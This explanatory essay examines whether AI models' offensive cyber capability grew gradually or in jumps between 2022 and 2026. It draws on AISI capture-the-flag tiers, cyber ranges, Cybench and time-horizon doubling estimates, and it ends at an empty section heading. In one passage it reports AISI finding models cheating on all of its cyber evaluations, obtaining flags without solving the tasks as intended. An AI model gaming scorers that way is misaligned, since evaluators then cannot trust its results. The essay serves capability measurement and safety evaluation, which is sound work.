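# Did AI offensive cyber capability grow gradually or in jumps, 2022 to 2026?

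## What is being measured, and what would count as a jump

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find a weakness in a computer system, use it to break in, and reach something the owner meant to protect. Until recently, skilled people and the tools they wrote did this work. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do part of it because they can write code, run commands and read the results. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, has tracked this ability since 2023.

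AISI's chart of beginner exercises starts with models from November 2022. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks as late as spring 2024. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated company network with no human help, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

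We know where that stretch began and ended, but not whether progress in between was gradual or sudden, and official descriptions support both readings. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, responded to the December result with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The post's summary line refers to "unrelenting progress", which sounds more gradual. AISI had earlier described Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company Anthropic announced in April 2026, as a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. These descriptions may be compatible, depending on which skill one measures and what one means by a jump.

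### The parts of an attack

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. An *exploit* is a working input or program that uses the flaw to cause unauthorised behaviour. For example, if a program copies a message into memory without checking that it fits, noticing the missing check is vulnerability discovery. Writing a message that crashes the program, or makes it run the attacker's instructions, is exploit development, which requires much more precision.

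An intruder must also link steps together. A single exploit often gives a foothold on one machine, while what is worth stealing is on another. The intruder then has to learn what else is on the network and move through it. AISI notes that this involves dozens of steps and takes human experts hours, days or weeks.

A model can improve at one of these parts without improving equally at the others. Discovery can succeed despite many failed attempts, because many searchers can read different stretches of code at once and a wrong guess wastes only the time of whoever checks it. An exploit has to work, and a chain of steps has to keep working from start to finish, so a model that succeeds at each step most of the time can still fail nearly every complete attack.

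Mythos Preview's cyber skills seem to have advanced unevenly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, reviewed the public record in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and concluded that the model was a large advance in exploit development. Epoch was much less sure about vulnerability discovery. Companies with access to the model reported far more vulnerabilities than before, but Anthropic's programme also gave them up to $100 million in credits to spend on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The two skills also help each other. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, and Epoch thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms.

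Security researchers also sort vulnerabilities by who knows about them. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about. Once they learn of it and publish a fix, it becomes a *one-day* for anyone who has not installed the fix. Finding a zero-day means discovering something new, whereas an attack through a one-day can start from a public description. OpenAI runs CVE-Bench, a test on web applications, in what it calls a "0-day" setting, but the flaws in the test are already known, and the term means only that the model gets no source code and no description of the flaw.

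### The tests and their settings

Much of the early evidence comes from *capture-the-flag challenges* (CTFs), self-contained exercises in which the player recovers a hidden string, the flag. A simple one might be a small website with a single security flaw and a flag stored in a file that only the administrator should be able to open. AISI sorts its CTFs into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". Even the hardest test skills in isolation. Testing whether a model can link steps together requires a *cyber range*, a simulated network on which the model must carry out an attack in many connected stages. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

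A model's score on either kind of test depends on the test conditions. One is the *token budget*, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write in one attempt. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for its easier CTFs, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for the range, where Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit. Another is the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. For example, a scaffold may run each command the model writes and return the output.

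*Elicitation* is everything testers do to get a model's best performance, including wording the instructions, building the scaffold and setting the budget. If a tester rewrites the instructions and the same model's score rises from 20% to 35%, the gain comes from better elicitation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's caveat that better scaffolding, bigger budgets or a human steering the model could have raised even the December results. A low score therefore shows only the minimum a model can do, and a rise between two tests is clear evidence that the models improved only if the test conditions stayed the same.

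Testers also choose how many tries to count. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task on each try has a pass@1 of 10% but a pass@12 of about 72%, because the chance of failing twelve independent tries in a row is 0.9¹², or 28%. In Epoch's compilation, AISI's CTF figures are pass@1, while OpenAI reports pass@12 on its CTFs and pass@16 on its cyber ranges. A chart that mixed the raw figures would show jumps caused only by the different number of attempts.

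A test is *saturated* when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. This can happen well below 100%. ExploitGym is a set of 898 real vulnerabilities that models must use to run code of their own choosing. Its makers estimate that only 60 to 70% of the vulnerabilities allow this, so a model that scores 65% may have nothing left to gain. One of Epoch's explanations for why many people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is that many of the benchmarks on which they first compared the two were nearly saturated. A test can also be too hard for every model, in which case they all score zero even as they improve.

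### Four senses of "jump"

People who say that capability jumped may mean any of four things. An *above-trend point* is one model that scores well above the curve fitted to its predecessors. A *change of pace* is when the curve becomes steeper and stays steeper. A *threshold crossing* is when a model completes a task that no model has completed before, regardless of the trend. A *surprise* is a result that arrives earlier than informed people predicted.

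A hypothetical example shows how these can differ. A laboratory releases seven models, A to G, four months apart, and a tester gives each model one attempt at a 14-step exercise.

| Model | Steps completed | Line through A to D, extended | Finished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | no |
| B | 4 | 4 | no |
| C | 6 | 6 | no |
| D | 8 | 8 | no |
| E | 13 | 10 | no |
| F | 12 | 12 | no |
| G | 14 | 14 | yes |

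Model E completed 13 steps, above the trend of 10, but it crossed no threshold because it did not finish the exercise. Model G crossed the threshold but was on the trend line, as was F, so there was no change of pace either. Nobody could have known this when E came out, because a single high point could be an outlier or the start of a steeper curve until later models were tested. If the exercise had been longer and F and G had reached 16 and 19 steps, E would have marked a change of pace.

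The table alone doesn't show whether G's success was surprising, because that depends on how a forecaster used the earlier results. Extending the line from the first four models would have correctly predicted that G would be the first to finish. But someone who looked only at the last column would have seen six failures in a row and might have guessed that success was years away.

Real results don't fit these senses neatly either. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview is about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The same model crossed a threshold by being the first to finish The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. The change looks much less abrupt when measured by average steps completed, which was 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for the next best model. The December result surprised the people who built the test. According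 to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

A change of pace is harder to establish, because it requires several successive models and a fitted curve, and the choice of scale matters. Growth that doubles at regular intervals curves sharply upward on a linear axis but forms a straight line on a logarithmic one. For such growth, a change of pace means that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Record gains from the latest models are not enough to show this, because steady doubling also makes each gain larger than the last.

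### An earlier dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 and 2023, researchers had a version of this argument about language models in general. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute (the amount of calculation used in training). Scores then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In LaMDA, another family of models, scores rose only at 68 billion.

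Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the leaps come from the researcher's choice of measure. All-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three switched to a measure that gives partial credit, larger models got more of the digits right, and the ability improved gradually instead of appearing suddenly.

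If a model gets each step of an attack right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes all *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. For a 32-step attack, a model that is 80% reliable per step succeeds 0.08% of the time. The success rate rises to 0.6% at 85% reliability, 3.4% at 90%, 19% at 95% and 72% at 99%. If a tester gives each model ten attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is about 5% for the model at 85% and 88% for the model at 95%. Small, steady gains in reliability can therefore produce a long run of failures followed by a sudden success. This calculation alone is not enough to show that this happened in any given case, because real steps differ in difficulty, and a single hard one can block every attempt until a model arrives that can do it.

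Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They noted that exact matching could hide gradual gains, and on six of their tasks they checked a finer measure, cross-entropy loss, which reflects how much probability a model gives to the right answer. The loss improved even among small models whose task scores were still near random. They still considered exact matching an incomplete explanation for the leaps, partly because leaps also appeared on classification tasks, and partly because the loss did not let them predict the scale at which task scores would rise.

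Later work has complicated both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different points in its training, on two large multiple-choice exams. Performance rose sharply once the training loss fell below a certain value, even when continuous measures replaced right-or-wrong scoring. This suggests that the choice of scoring doesn't fully explain the jumps. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025), by contrast, tested 19 models and found a sudden rise that may not reflect a new ability. Scores stayed near zero up to a certain amount of training compute and then jumped, but the last step in one set of problems was a simple division, hardly something only large models can do. The paper proposes instead that errors accumulate across steps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions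 in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues had themselves allowed that some genuine discontinuities could exist.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly on a pass-or-fail measure but improves continuously on a finer one. For cyber attacks, the answer depends on what the measure is used for. A company cares whether an intruder reached its data, so for its purposes pass-or-fail is close to the right measure and the jump is real. The finer measure is better for predicting what the next model will do.

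The old dispute also used a different horizontal axis. Wei and colleagues plotted ability against model size and training compute, while the argument about cyber capability is mostly about calendar time. Ability can rise smoothly with compute and still jump over time if a laboratory goes from one model to a far larger one with nothing in between.

### The shape of growth and the chance of foreseeing it

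Whether growth was gradual and whether observers could have foreseen it are separate questions, though people often blur them by using the word "emergent". Observers can foresee a large jump if, for instance, a laboratory announces that its next model will use ten times the compute, and they can be surprised by gradual growth if they watch the wrong measure or misread a failure.

Wei and colleagues describe a misreading of that kind. Given a single example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be at fault, and proposed training a model of a different design at a similar size. PaLM, a later model of the same general design as GPT-3, could do the task once it was large enough, so GPT-3's developers had drawn the wrong lesson from an accurate score.

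Forecasts that keep missing in the same direction are also hard to interpret. The Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* (2026) that, according to AISI, cyber capability in 2026 advanced faster than AISI had forecast, even though it revised its forecasts upward throughout the year. This is strong evidence that the pace surprised forecasters, but weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because forecasts would fall behind whether growth sped up or was steady but faster than forecasters believed. Determining the shape requires scores from many models on the same test under the same conditions. To judge whether the growth was foreseeable, we need predictions recorded beforehand and the measurements available at the time, because a curve fitted in December 2026, even one that passes smoothly through all the earlier models, does not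 show that anyone could have drawn it in 2024.

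## Scores on capture-the-flag challenges

The longest run of comparable scores comes from capture-the-flag challenges. A program can check whether a model has submitted the right flag, so testers can easily repeat these exercises and run them on older models. AISI seems to have tested older models this way, because its series starts with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is a year older than the institute.

### AISI's four tiers

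UK AISI published its first detailed results in May 2024, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It gave five unnamed models 83 problems from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students, and 12 from CSAW, a competition for university students. It counted a problem as solved if the model succeeded in any of three tries. The best models solved more than half of the high-school problems. On the university problems, they could sometimes reverse-engineer a file (work out what a program does without its source code), but they made no progress on other types of problem.

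Later that year, AISI sorted its tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience, a practitioner three to ten, and an expert more than ten. AISI tested new models jointly with its American counterpart, US AISI. US AISI (2024) reports that in November 2024 Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 non-expert tasks at least once in ten tries, and 36% of the 14 apprentice tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 52% of the non-expert tasks and none of the apprentice ones. Every model failed the three tasks rated practitioner level or above.

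There were only 14 apprentice tasks, so each is worth about 7 percentage points, and the upgraded Sonnet beat the earlier version, which scored 29%, by one task. The results for OpenAI's o1 a month later were just as hard to interpret. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) put o1 at 79% on non-expert tasks, 11 points below the best earlier model, and at 46% on apprentice tasks. Their public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives 36% for the apprentice tasks instead. The institutes tested an early version of o1 that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so some of its failures may have had little to do with hacking skill.

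The trend is clearer over a longer period. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, shows the best score on apprentice-level tasks rising from below 9% in late 2023 to 50% two years later. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

| Date | Tier | Best score | How AISI counted |
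|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Apprentice | under 9% | average over attempts |
| Early 2024 | Apprentice | just over 10% | average over attempts |
| November 2024 | Technical non-expert | 90% | pass@10 |
| November 2024 | Apprentice | 36% | pass@10 |
| November 2024 | Practitioner and above | 0 of 3 tasks | pass@10 |
| Late 2025 | Apprentice | 50% | average over attempts |
| April 2026 | Expert | 73% | average over five attempts |

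These rows don't form a single curve, because pass@10 gives higher scores than an average over attempts. The 36% from November 2024 falls between 10% and 50% partly because the scoring methods differ.

The token budget also changes, from 2.5 million on the two lower tiers to 50 million on the practitioner and expert tasks. AISI's chart for those harder tasks starts only in August 2025. Comparing Mythos Preview's 73% with an apprentice score from the other chart mixes the effect of harder tasks with the effect of a bigger budget.

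AISI also changed the tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a suite that had grown to 96 tasks by July 2026, from which AISI keeps a subset of 70 for comparison with older models. The subset has 18 non-expert, 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and 8 expert tasks, a much larger share of hard tasks than in the 47-task suite of late 2024. A model that solved every non-expert and apprentice task and nothing harder would have scored over 90% on the 2024 suite but 61% on the later subset. Reporting each tier separately avoids this problem, but the expert tier is still small, and if it has eight tasks, each is worth 12.5 percentage points.

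### Public benchmarks

Researchers outside government built public benchmarks from similar competitions. InterCode-CTF (2023) has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a high-school competition, and NYU CTF Bench (2024) has 200 from CSAW, a university competition. AISI's May 2024 results used problems from the same two competitions, so they give a rough idea of models' ability at the time. Models solved more than half of the high-school problems but very few of the university ones. Scores on InterCode-CTF later rose, partly because researchers built better scaffolds.

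Cybench (2024), developed by researchers at Stanford University, is harder. Its 40 tasks come from four professional-level competitions. Each task has a *first solve time*, which is how long the first human team to solve it took during the contest. These times range from less than ten minutes to many hours.

*Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, a post by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that the best Cybench score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models were still below 25% in late 2024, and scores rose fastest in the second half of 2025. Anthropic's system cards, published with its models, report scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026.

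The 82% and the 0.89 are both from November 2025. Irregular notes that some scores in its chart cover only a subset of the problems. Differences in the problems covered or in the number of attempts could explain the gap.

US AISI tested o1 on the 40 Cybench tasks, giving it ten attempts at each and stopping an attempt after 100 messages. o1 succeeded in 35% of all attempts. It solved about 18 tasks (45%) at least once, succeeding in nearly 80% of its attempts at those tasks, and failed the other 22 every time. If every task had been equally hard for it, a 35% chance per attempt would have let it solve nearly 99% of them within ten tries. Its score therefore depended mostly on how many tasks it could solve at all, and much less on the number of tries.

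### Why scores follow an S-curve

Suppose most tasks on a benchmark are about equally hard, as they tend to be when their makers have one kind of player in mind. At first, nearly all the tasks are too hard, and the score stays near zero even if models improve considerably and get further into each task before failing. Once models reach the difficulty of most tasks, a modest improvement lets them solve many more. The score flattens when only a few unusually hard tasks are left.

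A made-up example shows how strong this effect is. Suppose each new model multiplies the odds of solving any given task by five, so that a 17% success rate (odds of 1 to 5) becomes 50% (even odds) with the next model and 83% (odds of 5 to 1) with the one after. The models take an easy test, a medium test with odds 25 times worse, and a hard test with odds 25 times worse again.

| Model | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
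|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 4% | 0% |
| 3 | 83% | 17% | 1% |
| 4 | 96% | 50% | 4% |
| 5 | 99% | 83% | 17% |
| 6 | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| 7 | 100% | 99% | 83% |

Progress here is perfectly steady, but neither the medium test nor the hard test alone would show that. Scores on the medium test barely change at first, then rise from 17% to 83% in two releases, then level off. On the hard test, four models in a row fail almost completely.

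The pattern is harder to read when testers replace a saturated test. If they used the easy test for models 1 to 4 and the hard test from model 5 on, the scores would run 17%, 50%, 83%, 96%, 17%, 50%, 83%. The chart would show two steep climbs with a drop between them, but not how much better model 5 was than model 4. Running the old models on the hard test helps only a little, because they all score about zero.

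The same thing happens with the longest tasks. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* looks at the six longest in the institute's suite, each of which AISI estimates would take a human expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI keeps the token budget low partly so that scores stay low enough to compare models. Results on these six tasks don't show whether Mythos Preview was slightly or vastly better than it needed to be to solve them.

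This does not prove that real growth was steady. If model 4 in the example had multiplied the odds by 25, the score on the medium test would have risen from 17% to 83% in one release because of a real jump in capability. Converting scores back into odds can help check for such jumps, because it undoes some of the stretching in the middle of the curve.

Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024, or odds of 1 to 9, to 82% in November 2025, or odds of about 4.6 to 1. If we use 25% as the score for late 2024, the odds tripled during 2024 and then grew about fourteenfold over the following year, which looks like an acceleration. If we instead use o1's 35% from December 2024, the odds grew about fivefold and then eightfold, and because the second period was somewhat longer, the pace hardly changed. The conversion to odds assumes that all tasks behave alike, which o1's results contradict, and the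 two late-2024 scores come from different testers. The Cybench scores are therefore compatible with a real acceleration in 2025, but they are weak evidence for one.

The second check is to compare tests of different difficulty over the same period. Irregular has a private suite of tasks in three tiers. Scores on the easy and medium tiers improved steadily over 18 months, while scores on the hard tier stayed near zero until mid-2025 and then reached about 60% by late autumn. Steady growth would also lead to the hard tier improving last. The speed is more surprising, since a rise from near zero to 60% in roughly half a year is a very large gain in odds. However, Irregular collected its data points at different times and with different scaffolds, and it attributes the rise to better reasoning, better training data and better tools around the models. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise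 came from the models alone.

### Published solutions

Players often publish their solutions online after a competition ends, so a model trained on web text may have learned the solution to a task before being tested on it. This *contamination* can distort the shape of the trend in scores over time, as well as their level. A newer model's training data is usually more recent and may include solutions that were missing from its predecessors' data, so its score can rise without any gain in skill.

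AISI checked for contamination in its 2024 tests by adding ten private, expert-written tasks. The models did about as well on these as on the public ones, which suggests that they weren't relying much on remembered solutions. By November 2024, 32 of the 47 tasks in AISI's suite were private. Scores on Irregular's hard tier, which is also private, rose steeply in the same months as Cybench scores. Contamination may well have inflated some public scores, but it can't easily explain a rise that also appears on unpublished tasks.

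Irregular says that the Cybench chart lowers the scores of some older models to correct for contamination. If newer models' scores were not corrected in the same way, the correction makes the rise look steeper.

A model can also obtain a flag without solving the task as intended. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 post in which the institute says it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An automatic scorer that checks only the flag would count a cheating run as a success, so someone has to read the transcripts to identify the genuine solutions. This review matters more as scores approach 100%, because a few illegitimate successes can then decide whether a test looks saturated.

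### Contests and a study with human participants

Live contests avoid part of the contamination problem because the solutions to new tasks are not yet public. They also compare models with people who are trying to win. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, opened two competitions to AI entrants. The AI entrants placed in the top 5% of 400 teams in AI vs. Humans and in the top 10% of 8,000 teams in Cyber Apocalypse.

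A ranking depends on who else enters, and a contest with 8,000 teams probably attracts many beginners, so an AI system could place in the top 10% and still fail the hardest tasks. Even so, these are strong results for early 2025, when nearly every model still failed Irregular's hardest private tasks. Petrov and Volkov argue that some earlier evaluations had dramatically underestimated what AI systems could do. Their remedy was to let outsiders compete to get the best performance out of the models, instead of relying on one in-house team. If they are right, some scores in the official series were low because the testers didn't get the best performance out of the models.

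*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by RAND, an American research institute, of how much AI helps people. The participants were novices and more technical people, including some with a background in cybersecurity. They had up to eight hours and could use the leading models of August 2025 as chatbots. They almost never solved the harder challenges, and the improvement from AI help was not statistically significant.

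RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands by itself, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

Scores rose from almost nothing to complete success between August 2025 and April 2026, but this doesn't show how much the models themselves improved, because the division of labour between person and model also changed. A person with a chatbot has to describe the problem, copy out the suggested command, run it, notice what matters in the output and type it back. An agent does all of this itself, quickly and hundreds of times over. Separating the two changes would require running the August 2025 models as agents on the same challenges.

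AISI's results suggest that those older models would have had some success. By late 2025, the best agents in its tests solved half of the apprentice tasks and a few expert ones. I suspect the RAND comparison overstates how much the models improved, and more accurately reflects how much more an unskilled person could do with them.

In the retest, Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on a target. They treat this mainly as a warning that agents could exploit half-repaired systems, but it also means that not every solution started from scratch.

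### The order in which the tiers fell

AISI's tiers describe how much experience a person would need, but AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find difficult. Even so, models progressed through the tiers in order of the experience required. In spring 2024 they could solve much of the high-school material but little of the university material. In November 2024 the best scores were 90% on non-expert tasks, 36% on apprentice tasks and zero on the higher tiers. A model first completed an expert-level task in 2025, when models were still failing about half of their attempts at apprentice tasks.

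Results on individual Cybench tasks show a similar pattern. In US AISI's tests, o1 solved every task that any of the earlier models had solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them had.

Someone tracking all the tiers could therefore use progress on one to anticipate progress on the next. The November 2024 results gave good reason to expect that apprentice scores would keep rising and that practitioner tasks would follow. Someone tracking only expert tasks would have seen nothing but failures until April 2025.

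The timing was much harder to predict than the order. The best apprentice score took about two years to go from under 9% to 50%, while the best expert score went from zero to 73% in about one. The twentyfold larger token budget on the expert tasks and the small number of tasks in that tier may each explain some of the difference. The models may also have been improving faster by then, but confirming that would require a common scale of difficulty across the tiers.

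## Trend lines fitted across many models

The time a task takes a skilled person is a rough measure of its difficulty that can be compared across benchmarks. METR, a research non-profit, uses this measure to track how well models do software engineering, and Peters (2025) applied it to hacking in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes with a stated probability. A curve fitted to the horizons of successive models gives the horizon's *doubling time*.

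### How the method works

The tester needs a human completion time for every task, either from timing experts or from asking them for estimates. Each model then attempts all the tasks. Models tend to succeed less often as tasks get longer, so the tester fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near zero:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a · (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and P(t) is the model's chance of completing it. For each model, the fit finds h, the value of t at which P(t) is 50%, and a, which sets how steeply P(t) falls as tasks get longer.

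Peters explains that the formula comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to help exam designers compare students who had answered different questions. In an exam, the student's ability takes the place of log₂ h and the question's difficulty takes the place of log₂ t. METR's idea was to measure difficulty by how long a task takes a human.

A horizon means little without its success rate. For example, a model with an h of 60 minutes and an a of 0.7 completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 67% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is an hour, but its 80% horizon is only 15 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is h · 2^(−1.39/a).

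The last step is to fit an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date:

H(m) = H₀ · 2^(m/D)

H₀ is the horizon at the start of the series, m is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time. Plotted against m on a base-2 logarithmic scale, the horizon is a straight line with a slope of 1/D. A doubling time of 8 months multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by almost 6.

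Some errors in the human times don't affect the trend. If the experts all took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. A percentage error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the doubling time.

A steeper logistic curve also makes progress look more sudden. With an a of 0.7, horizons must double about four times for success on tasks of a fixed length to rise from 20% to 80%, which takes 19 months if they double every 4.7 months. With an a of 2, the same rise would take six or seven months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, describes an MIT study of text-based office work in which success fell only slowly as tasks got longer. The researchers concluded that automation there was more like a rising tide than a series of crashing waves.

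### Peters and Lyptus Research

Peters combined 552 tasks from five benchmarks. Two consist of short terminal commands, many of which take an expert a few seconds. The other three are InterCode-CTF, 50 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, and Cybench, whose hardest task took 25 hours for the first human team to solve. Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about 6 minutes, and that horizons had doubled roughly every 5 months since 2019.

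Peters paid for the project himself and called it a rough research note. Each model had one attempt at each task. o4-mini, a small model, ranked above the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Peters attributed to noise. The set had few tasks longer than about ten minutes, so a few lucky or unlucky results could change a strong model's horizon considerably.

The human times were also unreliable. Only Cybench's times were recorded, and Peters estimated most of the others with help from an AI model. A reader pointed out that Cybench's times come from the fastest team in a contest, not a typical expert. Peters agreed that this could be a major reason why his horizons were so much shorter than the roughly one hour METR had found for software engineering.

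Peters writes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that his work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, so the group's larger study is a revision of the first one, not an independent check. Peters had acknowledged that all his longer tasks came from competitions, which cover only a narrow part of real offensive work. Lyptus added CVE-Bench and CyberGym, two sets of vulnerabilities in real software, and had ten security professionals calibrate the human times for 291 tasks.

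According to the results Clark quotes, the doubling time was 9.8 months across leading models since 2019 and 5.7 months across those since 2024. The newest models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines. These figures are for a budget of two million tokens. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex reached 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

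Joining the two studies' results into one series would be misleading. The best horizon would rise from 6 minutes in June 2025 to 3.2 hours in February 2026, which is five doublings in eight months and far faster than either study found. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, a horizon of 3.2 hours in February 2026 implies roughly 70 minutes in June 2025, about twelve times Peters' figure. The new tasks, human times and token budgets probably explain most of the gap. The doubling times, 5 and 5.7 months, are much closer than the horizons.

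The two estimates no longer agree when both series start in 2019, since Lyptus's doubling time is then 9.8 months, nearly twice Peters' figure. GPT-2, the oldest model in both series, probably explains most of the difference. Counting back from 6 minutes at Peters' pace gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.03 seconds, shorter than any task in his set. The Decoder reports that Lyptus puts GPT-2's horizon at 30 seconds. GPT-2 could only continue a text, so Peters had to supply worked examples to get it to attempt the terminal commands, and he assigned it zero on every CTF.

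Lyptus's apparent acceleration, from 9.8 to 5.7 months, therefore relies on three models from before 2024, at least two of which could barely take the test, so it is weak evidence that the pace changed around 2024. The 5.7-month estimate is more useful because it excludes those models.

### AISI's estimates

UK AISI applied the method to its own self-contained tasks. It timed experts on over a third of them, used expert estimates for the rest, and measured horizons mainly at 80% success. It kept the budget low, at 2.5 million tokens per task, so that the horizons stayed measurable.

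In November 2025, the institute estimated that the horizons at 50% and 80% success were both doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

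The estimated doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 in one winter. Each estimate is fitted to a whole series of models, so it can fall because strong new models were added at the end or because the series starts later. If the November estimate included models from before late 2024, part of the fall came from leaving out that slower period.

| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
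|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, models since 2019 | 50% | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, models since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, models since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| UK AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| UK AISI, February 2026, models since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks, fitted by UK AISI, models since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

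Then came Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both landed well above the 8-month and the 4.7-month trends. To see how far above, start with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. UK AISI put its 80% horizon at 16 minutes. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about 6.3 months later, so the two doubling times predict:

- at 8 months per doubling, 16 × 2^(6.3/8) ≈ 28 minutes
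- at 4.7 months per doubling, 16 × 2^(6.3/4.7) ≈ 40 minutes

Mythos Preview's perfect record on the institute's six longest tasks (eight hours or more each) fits neither figure. If its 80% horizon had been 40 minutes, and its success had fallen with task length as in the example with an a of 0.7, it would have had about a 1 in 4 chance of completing an eight-hour task and less than a 1 in 4,000 chance of completing six in a row.

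This comparison is approximate. Sonnet 4.5 may lie below the fitted line, but even if the line was at 64 minutes when that model came out, the faster trend predicts less than three hours for April 2026. The institute also tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview than the one it first reported on, but an extra month of growth would add only about seven minutes to the 40 minutes.

Six tasks are too few to determine the horizon. A model that completes 80% of such tasks would complete all six about a quarter of the time, so the true 80% horizon could be around eight hours, somewhat less, or far more. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and the institute's error bars for both new models extend far upwards. The institute wrote that the two models could be an isolated break from the earlier rate of progress or part of a new, faster trend.

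The institute's comparison with software engineering slightly favours the first reading. When it added Mythos Preview to its fit of METR's results, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 months to 4, so the model was much closer to the existing trend in software engineering than in cyber. But METR's tests also have a ceiling, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which refits METR's data, follows METR's rule of leaving out models with 50% horizons above 16 hours.

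### Epoch's index of many benchmarks

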